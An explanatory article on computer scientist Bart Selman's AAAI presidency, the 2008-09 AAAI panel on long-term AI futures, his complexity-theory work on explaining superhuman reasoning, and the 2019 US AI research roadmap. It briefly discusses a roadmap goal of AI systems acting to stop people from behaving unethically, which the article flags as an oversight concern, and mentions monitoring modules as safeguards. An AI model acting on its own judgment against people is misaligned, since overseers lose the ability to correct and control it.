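# Bart Selman's AAAI presidency, 2020 to 2022, and his work on beneficial AI

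## Who is Bart Selman, and what did the 2008–09 AAAI panel conclude about long-term risk?

Bart Selman is a Dutch-American computer scientist at Cornell University. From 2020 to 2022 he was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society founded in 1979 that runs a large annual research conference. He succeeded Yolanda Gil and preceded Francesca Rossi. AAAI presidents normally serve two years as president-elect, two as president, and two as past president, according to AAAI's list of past officers. The president sits on the Executive Council, the society's governing board, with elected councilors. Selman was himself a councilor until 2002.

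Selman trained in physics at Delft, took a doctorate in computer science at Toronto in 1991 and worked at AT&T Bell Laboratories before Cornell. Much of his research is on automated reasoning (getting a machine to draw conclusions from stated facts and rules), planning (finding a sequence of actions that reaches a goal) and search (looking for an answer among too many candidates to try them all). Machine learning, by contrast, grew out of theories of pattern recognition, as Creighton noted in *Machine Reasoning and the Rise of Artificial General Intelligences* (2018), an interview with Selman. Selman also held a 2015 grant from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that funds research on keeping AI beneficial, co-founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley in 2016, and co-led a 20-year research roadmap for the United States.

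Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI with abilities as broad as a human's. An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI systems design ever more capable successors. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Value alignment means getting an AI system to pursue its objective in ways that respect human values. In the Future of Life Institute's *Bart Selman on the Promises and Perils of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Selman explained that this is hard because a system that learns to be good at one objective may violate basic human values while achieving it.

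### The panel and its brief

Selman's work on AI risk within AAAI began twelve years before his presidency. In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher who was then AAAI's president, commissioned a study of the long-term effects of AI on society, which he and Selman co-chaired. Talk of superintelligent machines was growing outside the field, and Horvitz told The New York Times he felt that "sooner or later we would have to make some sort of statement" (*Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man*, 2009). The mathematician I. J. Good had proposed the intelligence explosion in 1965. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge later popularised the "singularity", a moment when machines smarter than humans bring change so fast that the human era ends. By 2009 the inventor Ray Kurzweil was promising that such machines would bring longer lives and great wealth, while Bill Joy, a co-founder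 of Sun Microsystems, found the prospect unnerving. Horvitz told the newspaper that technologists were "replacing religion" and compared their ideas to the Rapture.

Under its terms of reference, which are still on AAAI's website, the panel had to consider the nature and timing of possible AI successes, including machines that match or surpass human intelligence. It also had to respond to worries about loss of human control, and consider whether the field needed guidelines for research and policies to constrain what autonomous systems do.

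AAAI lists 25 panel members, including the two chairs. They included Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun, Barbara Grosz and Margaret Boden. Eight of the 25 were past, sitting or future AAAI presidents, according to the society's list of officers, so this was very much the field's establishment examining its own field. Vinge, Kurzweil and Joy were not members.

The panelists discussed the questions by email and phone for several months, then met in February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast. AAAI dates the meeting to 21–22 February and The New York Times to 25 February; AAAI's dates are probably more reliable. A group photograph in AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* shows 19 of the 25 panelists. On 15 July, Horvitz and Selman moderated a public briefing with six other panelists at a large AI conference in Pasadena, according to the programme entry in IJCAI's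 *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009). In August, Horvitz and Selman published the panel's results under their own names as chairs in a short interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009).

### What the three subgroups found

David McAllester, a machine-learning theorist, chaired the subgroup on pace, concerns and control, which dealt with the radical scenarios. It reviewed earlier writing on the intelligence explosion and research on rules for the behaviour of autonomous systems, which the chairs likened to a formal version of Isaac Asimov's fictional Laws of Robotics. The subgroup expressed "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. It thought the public, novelists and futurists dwelt on extreme outcomes and overlooked the ordinary problems of building and fielding AI.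 It therefore suggested outreach to tell people outside the field that radical outcomes were unlikely, explain why scientists felt comfortable, and turn attention back to shorter-term challenges.

AAAI's page and the July conference programme list the subject of Milind Tambe's subgroup as the nature and timing of disruptive advances, but the corresponding section of the August report covers shorter-term challenges and doesn't discuss timing. The members wanted more research on using AI to protect privacy, on smooth handovers between automated reasoning and human control, and on machines that can explain their reasoning, goals and uncertainties. They also worried that criminals and hostile governments might use future malware that learns about a person or organisation over a long period and then secretly takes damaging actions. The chairs knew of no such attack, but the panel wanted defensive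 research to start before one occurred.

David Waltz's subgroup on ethical and legal issues asked who is liable when an autonomous system causes unforeseen harm, and whether current law could handle machines that make or advise on high-stakes decisions, such as medical treatment or weapons targeting. Its members also discussed systems that appear to care about people but have no such feelings, and they wanted ethicists, psychologists and legal scholars to join the research.

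Along with their scepticism, the panelists shared the view that more research on understanding and verifying the range of behaviours of complex computational systems would be valuable, to minimise unexpected outcomes. The two positions are compatible, because a large program can surprise its makers in expensive ways without designing its own successor, and anyone who builds one has reason to want better ways to check it. Another of the subgroup's recommendations is harder to reconcile with the panel's scepticism. Some panelists wanted researchers to define "intelligence explosion" better and distinguish different kinds of it, because this technical work would help to show how likely such an event was and what risks it carried. If the concept was still that loosely defined, it is not obvious how the panel could already know that the likelihood was low.

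Not everyone shared the comfort. *The Singularity* (2009), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, describes a computer scientist's conversation with McAllester about the singularity a few days after the newspaper article. McAllester would not commit to a date, but he said it could happen within the next couple of decades and would definitely happen eventually. The post uses "singularity" to mean the point where computers out-think humans, which someone can expect without expecting a runaway explosion. Still, McAllester chaired the subgroup whose scepticism the report conveys, and a reader of the report would not guess that he held this view.

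Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon University told The New York Times that he had arrived very optimistic and thinking that Joy and Kurzweil were far off in their predictions. The two-day meeting on long-term futures left him wanting to be more outspoken, in particular about the vast amounts of data that others were already collecting on people's personal lives.

### The comparison with 1975

The choice of Asilomar was significant because molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss recombinant DNA, a new technique for splicing genetic material from one organism into another. They had already halted certain experiments out of concern about biohazards, and the guidelines from the meeting allowed the work to continue.

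Horvitz and Selman wrote that they had picked the site mainly because it was "simply a fabulous place for a reflective meeting", but they accepted the symbolism up to a point. They shared the biologists' aim of social responsibility among scientists, and they wanted to produce a report as crisp and digestible as the one from 1975, for both scientists and the public. They wrote that the resemblance ended there, because the biologists had faced fast-moving developments and a recent moratorium, whereas AI had made "relatively graceful, ongoing progress" at a pace its own practitioners openly called disappointing. Some panelists thought the sense of urgency came from non-experts, and the chairs cited Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* and the film due to follow it as examples.

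This was a fair description of AI in 2009 but a weaker argument about the long term, since the panel's brief was to think about what would happen if AI succeeded, and slow progress up to 2009 has little bearing on that. Unlike the 1975 meeting, the AAAI panel produced no guidelines in its interim report, although AAAI had asked it to consider them and the word was part of the official name of McAllester's subgroup. Paul Berg, who had organised the 1975 meeting, told The New York Times that scientists should engage the public before the sides become entrenched, as had happened with genetically modified food. The AAAI panel did propose to engage the public, though mostly to reassure it.

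### Objections to the report

Readers who took AI risk seriously had good reason to complain that the panel advised scientists to share the rationale for their comfort but did not publish it. Horvitz and Selman wrote that panelists had reviewed the literature on the intelligence explosion, but they gave no argument against Good or Vinge, no probability and no range of dates. The closest they came to a reason was their remark about disappointing progress, which they offered to explain why AI was unlike genetics in 1975. In the chairs' defence, they called the text a "high-level summarization" of several findings and presented it as a stopgap until the final report.

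Published criticism came in 2012, when the interim report reappeared as a chapter, Horvitz and Selman's *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, in *Singularity Hypotheses*, a collection edited by Amnon Eden and three colleagues. Two short commentaries follow the chapter, and Itamar Arel, a machine-learning researcher, wrote the critical one. He thought the panel's conclusions reflected researchers' disappointment that the great breakthrough had not arrived, which had led them to fall back on a narrow idea of AI. He argued that a breakthrough might well come in the not so distant future, and pointed to "deep machine learning", layered systems loosely modelled on the brain's cortex, as a promising line of research. He wanted the field to assume that human-level AI was plausible and to ask how long people would be able to steer it, whether anyone could keep it from hostile hands,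 and how such machines would behave towards humans. Simply dismissing these scenarios, he warned, "may prove one day to be a historical mistake of epic proportions".

Arel did not refute the panel either. He based his case that a breakthrough could be near on the general promise of neuroscience, and much of the neuroscience he cited has had little to do with what came later. But he correctly named deep learning as the technique. In 2021 Selman said the panel had met before "the real deep learning revolution", which he treated as one of the main reasons the old consensus had gone.

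The other commentary, by Vinge, is surprisingly friendly given that the panel had just called his ideas unlikely. He listed points of agreement. He thought explicit AI research was only one part of a much larger push towards computing and automation, and that better software and hardware for collaboration was the most important measure for a good outcome. He added that the singularity was unlike climate change because talk of it was only partly about avoiding disaster, and more and more people would join the effort for happy reasons.

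### The missing final report and the hundred-year study

No final report seems to have appeared. The New York Times expected one before the end of 2009, and the 2012 reprint still describes it as not yet issued. In 2026 AAAI's page on the panel has the chairs' report, the slides from the July 2009 briefing and a link to the newspaper article, but nothing later. So the defence that the full reasoning was on its way turned out to be wrong.

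*One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) traces the project of the same name, known as AI100, directly to the 2008–09 study. Horvitz wrote that many of the panel's questions would not be easy to address in a single setting, so he wanted an institution that could keep returning to them. He took the idea to colleagues at Stanford University early in 2014, and the university accepted it in June. Every five years, a standing committee recruits a new panel of experts to assess the state of AI and its effects on society.

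Horvitz's founding memo lists eighteen topics, two of which take up the work of McAllester's subgroup. Under safety and autonomy, he called for using theorem proving, decision theory and program verification to establish that autonomous systems behave safely, and he noted that the 2009 panel had discussed this. Under loss of control, he asked whether dystopian outcomes were possible, how they might come about and what research would help. This was a more open position than the interim report's. He wrote that studies might show the feared outcomes to be infeasible, or might guide efforts to make them less likely. But his priorities had not changed much, and he still expected that delays in putting useful AI to work would outweigh the concerns some had voiced about it.

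AI100 published its third report on 10 November 2026, from a twelve-person panel under Michael Wooldridge of Oxford (Constantin, *Stanford AI100 report*, 2026). One of its twelve takeaways is that AI risks "once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging" (Smith, *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, 2026). The takeaways also list cybersecurity as a major area of risk, which makes the 2009 passage on malware look like the most far-sighted part of the interim report. Sheila McIlraith, one of the 25 panelists in 2008–09, now chairs the standing committee, according to AI100. The project also led to the AI Index, a yearly collection of data on the field (Stanford HAI, *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026*, 2026).

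### How Selman remembered it

In the 2021 interview with the Future of Life Institute, Selman recalled a group of "about 30 or 40 AI researchers", more than the 25 on the list, who felt that it was "almost too early to worry" about value alignment and the risks of AI. He thought they had been right at the time because AI was still a very academic discipline. In an older set of slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman similarly wrote that the subject deserved careful study but was not highly urgent, and that the panelists had found warnings from outside the field too alarmist.

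Both versions are milder than the text he and Horvitz signed in August 2009. Calling a worry too early leaves open that the danger is real, whereas the interim report said the panel judged the radical outcomes unlikely and suggested that scientists tell people so. Parts of the text do fit Selman's memory, such as the remarks on slow progress and the wish to concentrate on nearer problems, and private discussion at Asilomar may well have sounded more like "not yet" than "probably never". But anyone who knew the panel only from the 2021 interview would think it had postponed the question, when it had answered it, with at least one prominent dissenter. According to the slides, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds within five years. Selman, who was one of them, attributed the change mainly to machine perception finally starting to work.

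## What has Selman argued about superhuman AI and alignment?

On 4 January 2015 Selman spoke at a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, in a session called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?". The other speakers were Elon Musk, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher who had recently published a book on superintelligence. Vernor Vinge was on the discussion panel, according to the programme in the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015). Selman's slides on how researchers had changed their minds since the 2008–09 panel come from this talk. He also served on the organising committee for the conference, which covered scenarios his earlier panel had thought unlikely.

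Selman attributed the change mainly to progress in machine perception, which is a stronger argument than it first sounds. For fifty years researchers had developed methods for reasoning, planning and search on the assumption that something else would supply the input, but robots could not see or hear. Once they could, the older methods became usable in the real world, so one advance might make many others possible. Selman added that the core ideas of neural networks dated from the mid-1980s but had needed several orders of magnitude more data and computing power. He acknowledged that many researchers had moved away from neural networks and that the field had not predicted their success, which is a fairly strong reason to doubt that its lack of concern in 2009 was justified.

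Still, this is an argument that progress will speed up, and the slides contain no argument for an intelligence explosion itself. It is unclear how many researchers had changed their minds. The slides put it at "a good fraction", but Wallach, Gomes and colleagues quote Selman in *Control and Responsible Innovation in the Development of AI and Robotics* as saying at the same meeting that a majority now had some concern about superintelligence.

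Selman saw no consensus on what to do. The biologists of 1975 had faced immediate dangers in the laboratory and could physically contain their experiments, but AI researchers faced no such immediate danger and could not contain their work that way. He thought AI researchers might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones, but that restricting the underlying technologies, such as face recognition, would be much harder. He preferred safeguards built into AI systems, either provable limits on their behaviour or separate AI modules that monitor a running system.

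### The open letter and the Berkeley centre

That same month, the Future of Life Institute issued an open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). Its signatories called for more research on making AI robust and beneficial, and said that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The letter is mild and does not mention extinction, but a longer companion document with the same title, by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), includes the intelligence explosion among its long-term topics.

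Ju (2015) reported in *Cornell joins pleas for responsible AI research* that Selman and his Cornell colleague Carla Gomes helped write the letter. Russell and colleagues list him among eighteen people they thank for feedback on the companion document, so he was a contributor rather than the main author.

The agreement among researchers prompted Musk to pledge $10 million for research. Part of it funded three workshops at the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, where AI researchers met with ethicists, lawyers and safety engineers. Selman co-chaired the workshops with Stuart Russell of Berkeley, Wendell Wallach and Gary Marchant. In 2016 Russell set up the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Open Philanthropy (2016), which funded it, named Selman among the co-principal investigators and collaborators. This is probably why FLI later called him a co-founder of the center.

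### What the $24,950 was for

The Future of Life Institute chose 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants and planned to award them about $7 million, according to its *$11M AI safety research program launched*. Selman's project, "Scaling-up AI Systems: Insights From Computational Complexity", got $24,950, less than 0.5 per cent of that total.

The project was supposed to predict how quickly AI would go from human level to superhuman level. The summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Scaling-up AI Systems* (2023) starts from a "general consensus" among researchers that human-level AI would arrive within one or two decades. The technical abstract narrows this claim to "a range of cognitive tasks". But there was no such consensus. Russell and colleagues wrote in their companion document that researchers' assessments varied widely.

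Selman's tool was computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by how the work of solving them grows with their size. Selman, Gomes and Williams, in *Scaling-up AI Systems*, their slides from 2017, arranged problems on a ladder of complexity classes:

| Class | What it contains | Examples on the slides |
|---|---|---|
| P | Problems a computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of their size | Sorting, shortest path |
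| NP | Problems where a computer can check a proposed answer that quickly | SAT, scheduling |
| #P | Counting how many answers such a problem has | Probabilistic inference |
| PSPACE | Problems that need only a modest amount of memory, however long they take | Planning, bounded chess |
| EXP | Problems a computer can solve in exponential time | Go |

SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. It is NP-complete, so a fast method for SAT would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

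Selman and his colleagues thought that machines were moving up this ladder but that people might still be able to understand them. Their reason was that a large reasoning problem can have backdoor variables, a small set of variables that make the rest easy to solve once they are fixed. Suppose a timetabling problem has a million yes-or-no variables, which is too many to try every combination. If 30 of them form a backdoor, a solver only has to try about a billion settings of those 30, and quick deduction settles the rest. In the slides' terms, the machine "explains itself" by letting a person who wants to know why no timetable works look at 30 decisions instead of a million.

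A list of key variables shows people which decisions matter, but not why each combination fails. The idea also fits formal logic much better than neural networks, which have no list of named variables to pick from. In the slides, Selman expresses hope only "in the context of automated reasoning".

Selman soon became less hopeful. In an essay for the Hastings workshops' final report, he and Gomes wrote that people would be unable to fully understand how advanced systems weigh many factors at once, and would get only partial explanations. By 2021 he was warning that a system can easily produce a respectable explanation of a decision without mentioning race or gender, whatever the real cause.

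*AI Researcher Bart Selman* (Kumar, 2016), FLI's page on the project, lists workshops but no papers from the grant. One of those workshops was the first Hastings meeting, which had its own $180,000 grant. The 2017 slides are about whether people can understand superhuman machines and do not estimate how fast such machines will arrive. FLI does not list the prediction Selman had proposed to make, if he ever made it.

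### A proof too long to read

The slides include a test case that Selman kept using for years. It concerns sequences in which every term is +1 or −1. Each choice of a step d and a number of terms k gives a sum of every d-th term, x(d) + x(2d) + … + x(kd). The sequence's discrepancy is the largest absolute value that any of these sums reaches. In the 1930s the mathematician Paul Erdős conjectured that every infinite sequence of this kind has unbounded discrepancy.

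For a bound of 1, a person can prove this on paper. Here is a sequence of eleven terms that works:

+1, −1, −1, +1, −1, +1, +1, −1, −1, +1, +1

With d = 3, for example, the terms are −1, +1 and −1, and the running sums are −1, 0 and −1. But the sequence can't have a twelfth term. The sum of an even number of terms is always even, so it has to be 0 to stay within 1. With d = 6, the sixth term is +1, so the twelfth must be −1, but with d = 3, the first three terms add up to −1, so the twelfth must be +1. By the same rule, the first term determines the next nine, so no sequence can stay within 1 for twelve terms.

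A bound of 2 is much harder. In 2010 the Polymath project, a large online collaboration, found sequences of 1,124 terms, according to *SAT Solvers and Computer Algebra Systems* (2019). In 2014 Konev and Lisitsa turned the problem into a logical formula and gave it to a SAT solver, as described in their paper *A SAT Attack on the Erdős Discrepancy Conjecture*. The solver found a sequence of 1,160 terms and proved that 1,161 is impossible. Selman had no part in this work.

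The number of candidate sequences of length 1,161 has 350 digits, yet Gomes and Selman wrote that the solver needed less than an hour on a laptop. It also produced a proof in small steps that a short, separate program can check, so mathematicians don't have to trust the solver. Selman's figures for the size of the proof range from 8 GB on the slides to 13 GB in the essay, and at either size it is too long for a person to read.

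In the slides, Selman asks whether a version that humans can follow exists, and answers "likely… we conjecture". Terence Tao had already proved the full conjecture, for every bound, in 2015, which the slides do not mention. His proof, which mathematicians can read, shows that no infinite sequence stays within 2. It does not give the exact limit of 1,160, so it remains open whether a person could follow a proof of that. Tao also built on Polymath's results rather than simplifying the solver's output or finding its backdoor variables. The example is therefore weaker support for Selman's hypothesis than it appears.

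### Does worst-case hardness matter?

The classes on Selman's ladder describe the worst case, meaning how many steps a method may need on the hardest problem of a given size. Typical problems can be far easier, as Selman's own field has shown with SAT. He told Creighton in 2018 that reasoning programs had gone from combining 200 or 300 facts to combining millions in about 25 years, although SAT had been NP-complete all along. Backdoor variables partly explain this gap, and the slides ask about the "typical case", so he knew the objection well.

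I think the forecast he had promised faces a second, more serious difficulty. To be superhuman, a machine only has to outperform people, who are far from perfect. A chess program beat the world champion in 1997 without solving chess. So we can't predict from a task's complexity class whether machines will overtake humans at it, let alone when.

Complexity theory is more useful on the question of guarantees. Gomes and Selman compared Deep Blue, IBM's 1997 chess program, with AlphaZero, DeepMind's much stronger program from 2017. Nobody can prove that either program's moves are the best available. But Deep Blue systematically searched 15 to 20 moves ahead, so people could rely on it to avoid a loss within that range if it could. AlphaZero depends much more on a neural network's evaluation of a position, and carefully constructed images can cause similar networks to make mistakes. Wallach and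 colleagues printed Gomes and Selman's conclusion that AlphaZero was arguably less trustworthy than Deep Blue, even though it played better.

### Sokoban and the missing corner

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a worker pushes boxes through a maze onto marked squares. The worker cannot pull boxes, so a box in a corner is stuck. In the May 2021 interview with the Future of Life Institute, Selman said that traditional planning programs could manage about a hundred pushes. His group trained a neural network by reinforcement learning, which uses trial and reward, and it solved puzzles of 1,500 to 2,000 steps.

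The group then examined what the network had learned and found that it had no general concept of a corner. It avoided a particular corner only if it had already encountered a box stuck there. Human players learn in their first minute that boxes get stuck in corners. Selman's students did not believe him until they ran the experiment.

The published work supports the first half of this story. In *Solving Hard AI Planning Instances Using Curriculum-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Feng, Gomes and Selman reported solving, within a day of training, hard puzzles that other modern solvers could not solve in any reasonable time. The network began with easy sub-tasks and worked up to the full puzzle. The follow-up, *A Novel Automated Curriculum Strategy to Solve Hard Sokoban Planning Instances* (2021), automated the choice of sub-tasks and targeted puzzles that were still unsolved. The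 evidence for the corners is Selman's informal account in the interview, which gives no numbers. The 2020 abstract has a rather different emphasis, presenting the method as one that "automatically uncovers domain structure".

The interviewer, Lucas Perry, asked whether the example would illustrate misalignment if people found pushing boxes into corners morally abhorrent. Selman agreed that it would, and said a system can pass the final test in ways its makers would never have expected, without having learned things that are obvious to them.

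The analogy is limited because a box in a corner usually makes the puzzle unsolvable, so the network's own objective penalises the mistake and more training should remove it. The harder alignment problem is a system that violates a human value and scores just as well, or better. Sokoban is good evidence that high performance can hide strange gaps in knowledge, but weak evidence about what a system without those gaps would do.

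### The 2021 interview

Selman's better example of misalignment was social media. Companies maximise the time people spend online, and fairly simple algorithms that promote whatever gets watched had helped to spread fake news. He called this a value alignment problem between society and the companies, and he did not expect a researcher to solve it with a better algorithm. He wanted developers to find out what knowledge a system relies on and to pursue several objectives at once. His work with Gomes on hydropower dams in the Amazon is an example of pursuing several objectives. Their programs map the trade-offs between energy, river connectivity, sediment and earthquake risk, and leave the choice to policymakers.

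Selman supported alignment research but complained that people in the field sometimes "gloss over" whether common values exist, when groups within a single country can barely understand each other's. He hoped a superintelligence might model everyone's point of view and help them to agree. This seems to conflict with his doubts, earlier in the conversation, that a superintelligence would have anything especially clever to say about income inequality. Perry objected that a mind able to run 10,000 human minds inside itself would surely outdo people at everything. Selman agreed about mathematics, science and games, but for politics and daily life he relied mostly on the intuition that very clever people don't stand out in dinner conversation.

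He expected AGI in 20 to 25 years, between 2041 and 2046, and thought it almost inevitable. The 2015 grant summary had implied human-level AI between 2025 and 2035, and in 2018 he estimated that machines would need 20 or 30 years to build up a young adult's knowledge. These milestones differ slightly, but his predicted dates were getting later while he described the field as accelerating.

Selman said the existential threat from AI was real but its timescale unclear, and he expected practical problems such as AI-driven cyberattacks to take up most people's attention first. He thought the biggest short-term risk was that a few companies would capture most of the benefits. His worst case was autonomous weapons, which he thought could be as bad as nuclear war. He had already told Carmichael, in *How UC Berkeley's New Center Could Prevent a Military A.I. Apocalypse*, that an arms race in such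 weapons was the most concrete danger he saw. In 2021 he favoured treaties and liked the principle that a human should always make the decision to kill, but he would not treat it as an absolute rule, because some defensive systems have to react faster than a person can.

Perry pressed Selman hardest on openness. Selman wanted countries and companies to share their systems so that more researchers could examine them, and regretted that outsiders could not study AlphaZero. Perry replied that sharing the best systems would bring AGI closer and put it in the hands of people who might misuse it. Selman accepted both points, but thought openness better overall because researchers could develop common safety standards, as they had in synthetic biology. Perry then asked why anyone would share a "final invention" that could make every later discovery by itself. Selman answered that science has no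 endpoint, which misses the point of the question, and that a country with the best AI would still have to worry about other countries' nuclear weapons.

### The presidential address

Selman gave his presidential address, "The State of AI", on 24 February 2022. In its abstract, *Presidential Address* (2022), he argued that the next level of AI would have to combine learning from data with explicit knowledge and human feedback, to produce "human-aligned intelligent systems". He also thought deep learning was reuniting a field that had split into specialities.

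The talk was mainly about scientific discovery, according to AIhub's *Bart Selman's presidential address at #AAAI2022* (2022). Selman presented the Erdős result, whose proof has more than a billion steps, as an "incomprehensible truth" and predicted that machine-discovered truths would augment human mathematics. He also described a system that works out crystal structures from X-ray patterns in minutes, a task that had typically taken researchers a year. AIhub's account presents Sokoban as a success story and mentions neither corners nor existential risk. Selman suggested that the Sokoban method, scaled up a hundredfold or a thousandfold, might discover algorithms or mathematics in general, but he stressed that this was still far off.

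Less than five years later, during a wave of AI results, djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months. AI was discovering algorithms too. Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) described a new method for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, whose human authors credited the main ideas entirely to an AI model. Selman had the direction right, but much of this work came from general-purpose models rather than a scaled-up puzzle planner. His phrase "incomprehensible truths" has held up less well. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) reported that OpenAI's AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis that month, and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. The hypothesis was a long-standing assumption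 that a standard form of SAT takes exponential time. The simpler proofs fit Selman's 2017 guess, that people would find readable versions of machine proofs, better than they fit the billion-step proof he showed in 2022.

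## What did the 20-year research roadmap propose, and what came of it?

In the summer of 2018 the Computing Community Consortium (CCC), a US body that gathers computer scientists' views on research priorities, decided that AI should have a research roadmap like the 2009 one for robotics. It brought in AAAI as a partner. Yolanda Gil, then AAAI's president, and Selman, then president-elect, led the work, so the roadmap dates from just before his term. It was meant to inform federal research priorities and spending, according to Douglas's *CCC @ AAAS 2020* (2020).

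Three two-day workshops followed between November 2018 and January 2019. Gil and Selman (2019), in *A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US*, counted 91 participants from 41 academic institutions and nine industrial partners. Ten days after the last workshop, more than 500 people attended a town hall at AAAI's 2019 conference on a preliminary version of the roadmap. A full draft went out for comment in May, and the final text appeared on 6 August. More than 100 researchers had contributed by then, according to the Computing Research Association's *A 20-Year Community Roadmap for AI Research in the US is Released* (2019).

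The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of US academic computer science, supported the project with grants. A mostly academic group was therefore using public money to argue for more government funding. That is normal for a research roadmap, but it is a reason to examine closely the claims about what only universities can do.

### The three research themes

"Integrated intelligence" means combining abilities that researchers usually study separately, such as language, reasoning and memory, and adapting the result to a particular person or organisation. In one of the roadmap's fictional examples, set in 2036, a small company's AI adviser reads about unrest in a region of Indonesia where the company has no suppliers. It infers that the government will probably move security forces away from the Strait of Malacca, that piracy there will rise, and that the company's shipments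 may arrive late. The managers then arrange other suppliers and routes.

"Meaningful interaction" is about machines that work well with people. In one example, a tenant called Susan finds an eviction notice on her door and asks her AI assistant to find short-term housing. Because her lease has eight months left, the assistant asks what is wrong. It finds the relevant law, explains the difficult parts and offers to put her in touch with legal aid. It must not reveal the eviction to anyone without her approval.

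"Self-aware learning" refers to systems that can measure their own uncertainty, learn from small amounts of data and choose what to observe next. It doesn't imply consciousness. A system for designing materials would identify which of its predictions were uncertain and choose the next experiment to test them. Selman's Sokoban network, which had no concept of a corner, is a good example of a system that lacks this kind of self-knowledge.

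Each topic in the roadmap has milestones for five, ten and fifteen years and a "stretch goal" for 2040. Some were much too cautious. The contributors set a fifteen-year milestone, for about 2034, of conversation that changes subject and returns to an earlier one, but ordinary chatbots could do this by 2023. In a February 2020 talk that Selman delivered for her, Gil suggested that AI systems might co-author scientific papers by 2040, possibly pursuing hypotheses independently. By November 2026, AI had supplied the main ideas for the network algorithm that Aaronson described.

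The introduction also contains a flat prediction that even after 20 years AI systems "will be far from having general intelligent capabilities". This is hard to reconcile with Selman's own forecast in 2021 that AGI would arrive between 2041 and 2046. If both were right, AI would be far from general intelligence in 2039 but reach it two to seven years later. Selman may have changed his mind, or the sentence may have been a compromise among many contributors.

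### What the researchers asked for

The largest request was for a national AI infrastructure. It included shared datasets, software and testbeds, a series of research challenges, and two new kinds of institution:

| | National AI Research Centers | Mission-Driven AI Laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Long-term research on a central topic, shared by several universities | Developing AI in a real setting, such as a hospital, home or school |
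| Researchers | About 100 faculty | About 50 permanent researchers and 50 visitors from the centers |
| Engineers | About 200 | 100 to 200, including technicians |
| Others | About 500 students | About 100 subject experts and staff |
| Funding | Ten years | Ten years |

Gil and Selman also recommended training at every level from school to doctorate, programmes to keep researchers in universities, and wider recruitment. They insisted that none of the money for this should come out of existing research grants.

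The roadmap argued that companies had the data, specialised computers and engineers, but mostly worked on near-term products. Universities asked the long-term questions but could not afford the experiments, and were losing many of their AI faculty to industry. The point about resources has held up well. The roadmap also claimed that industry would produce only "limited innovations" without academic answers to basic questions, which has not held up, because company laboratories did a lot of the basic research themselves and built the systems behind much of the recent progress in mathematics.

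Selman also argued for the infrastructure at the same session of a scientific meeting in Seattle in February 2020. Douglas reported his two reasons, which were that self-driving cars, drones and other autonomous systems were entering society and that AI research was moving out of universities into real-world applications. Selman expected that by about 2030 a thousand dollars would buy computing power and storage to match the human brain, and that the effects on jobs, warfare, safety and ethics would then reach everybody.

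This is a good argument for taking AI seriously, but it doesn't show that a national infrastructure would improve AI's effects. The missing step is probably that it would let researchers outside the companies study powerful systems and work on problems with no quick commercial return. But shared computing and data also help people build more capable AI. Lucas Perry later raised much the same objection to Selman's argument for openness.

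### Safety, values and control

The recommendations list "AI safety engineering" and analysis of AI's effects on society as examples of interdisciplinary fields that deserve incentives. A separate item on ethics and policy calls for making ethics and responsibility "central elements" in the design and operation of AI systems. The page counts suggest that these topics had a lower priority. In the chapter of recommendations, infrastructure takes up about thirteen pages and the workforce about six, including roughly one on ethics and policy.

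The research chapters include a subsection on alignment with human values, which came out of the workshop on interaction led by Kathy McKeown of Columbia and Dan Weld of the University of Washington. The subsection describes alignment as necessary for AI systems to behave ethically and in people's interests, and says that society will also need guidelines, policies and regulations. But its examples concern everyday manners, such as knowing that it may be acceptable to borrow someone's pen but not their coffee mug. This differs from the alignment problem that Selman described in 2021, because knowing such a rule does not give a system a reason to follow it when breaking it would score better.

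The subsection's goal for 2040 is more ambitious than its examples. By then, AI systems would reliably reason about the ethics of what they do and act to prevent people and other AI systems from behaving unethically. A machine that stops people from doing what it judges wrong has considerable power over them, so it matters who can overrule it.

The roadmap gives part of an answer in a later subsection on user control. It says that users should be able to assess and change a system's behaviour and intervene when it makes mistakes, and that developers are accountable for the effects of their systems. It also calls for policies requiring institutional review boards, which vet research on human subjects, to oversee AI research, with equivalents in industry. This proposal was firmer than anything in the interim report of AAAI's 2008–09 panel.

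Other goals in the roadmap point the other way. One fifteen-year milestone is for AI systems to need no routine manual inspection, with support staff coming only on request, possibly from the system itself. Another, due after only five years, is for systems to generate persuasive arguments based on experiences they share with the user, although the chapter also calls for protection against manipulation. The contributors were planning for helpful assistants, and they forecast that nothing close to a general intelligence would exist before 2040. On that forecast, loss of control to a superhuman machine would fall outside their planning period.

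An audience member in Seattle asked how researchers could prevent misuse. Selman answered that dual use, meaning the same technology can serve good and bad ends, was an inherent problem. He said society must work to align AI with human values, and that government grants should continue to address ethics and long-term impacts.

### The 2021 response on a national research resource

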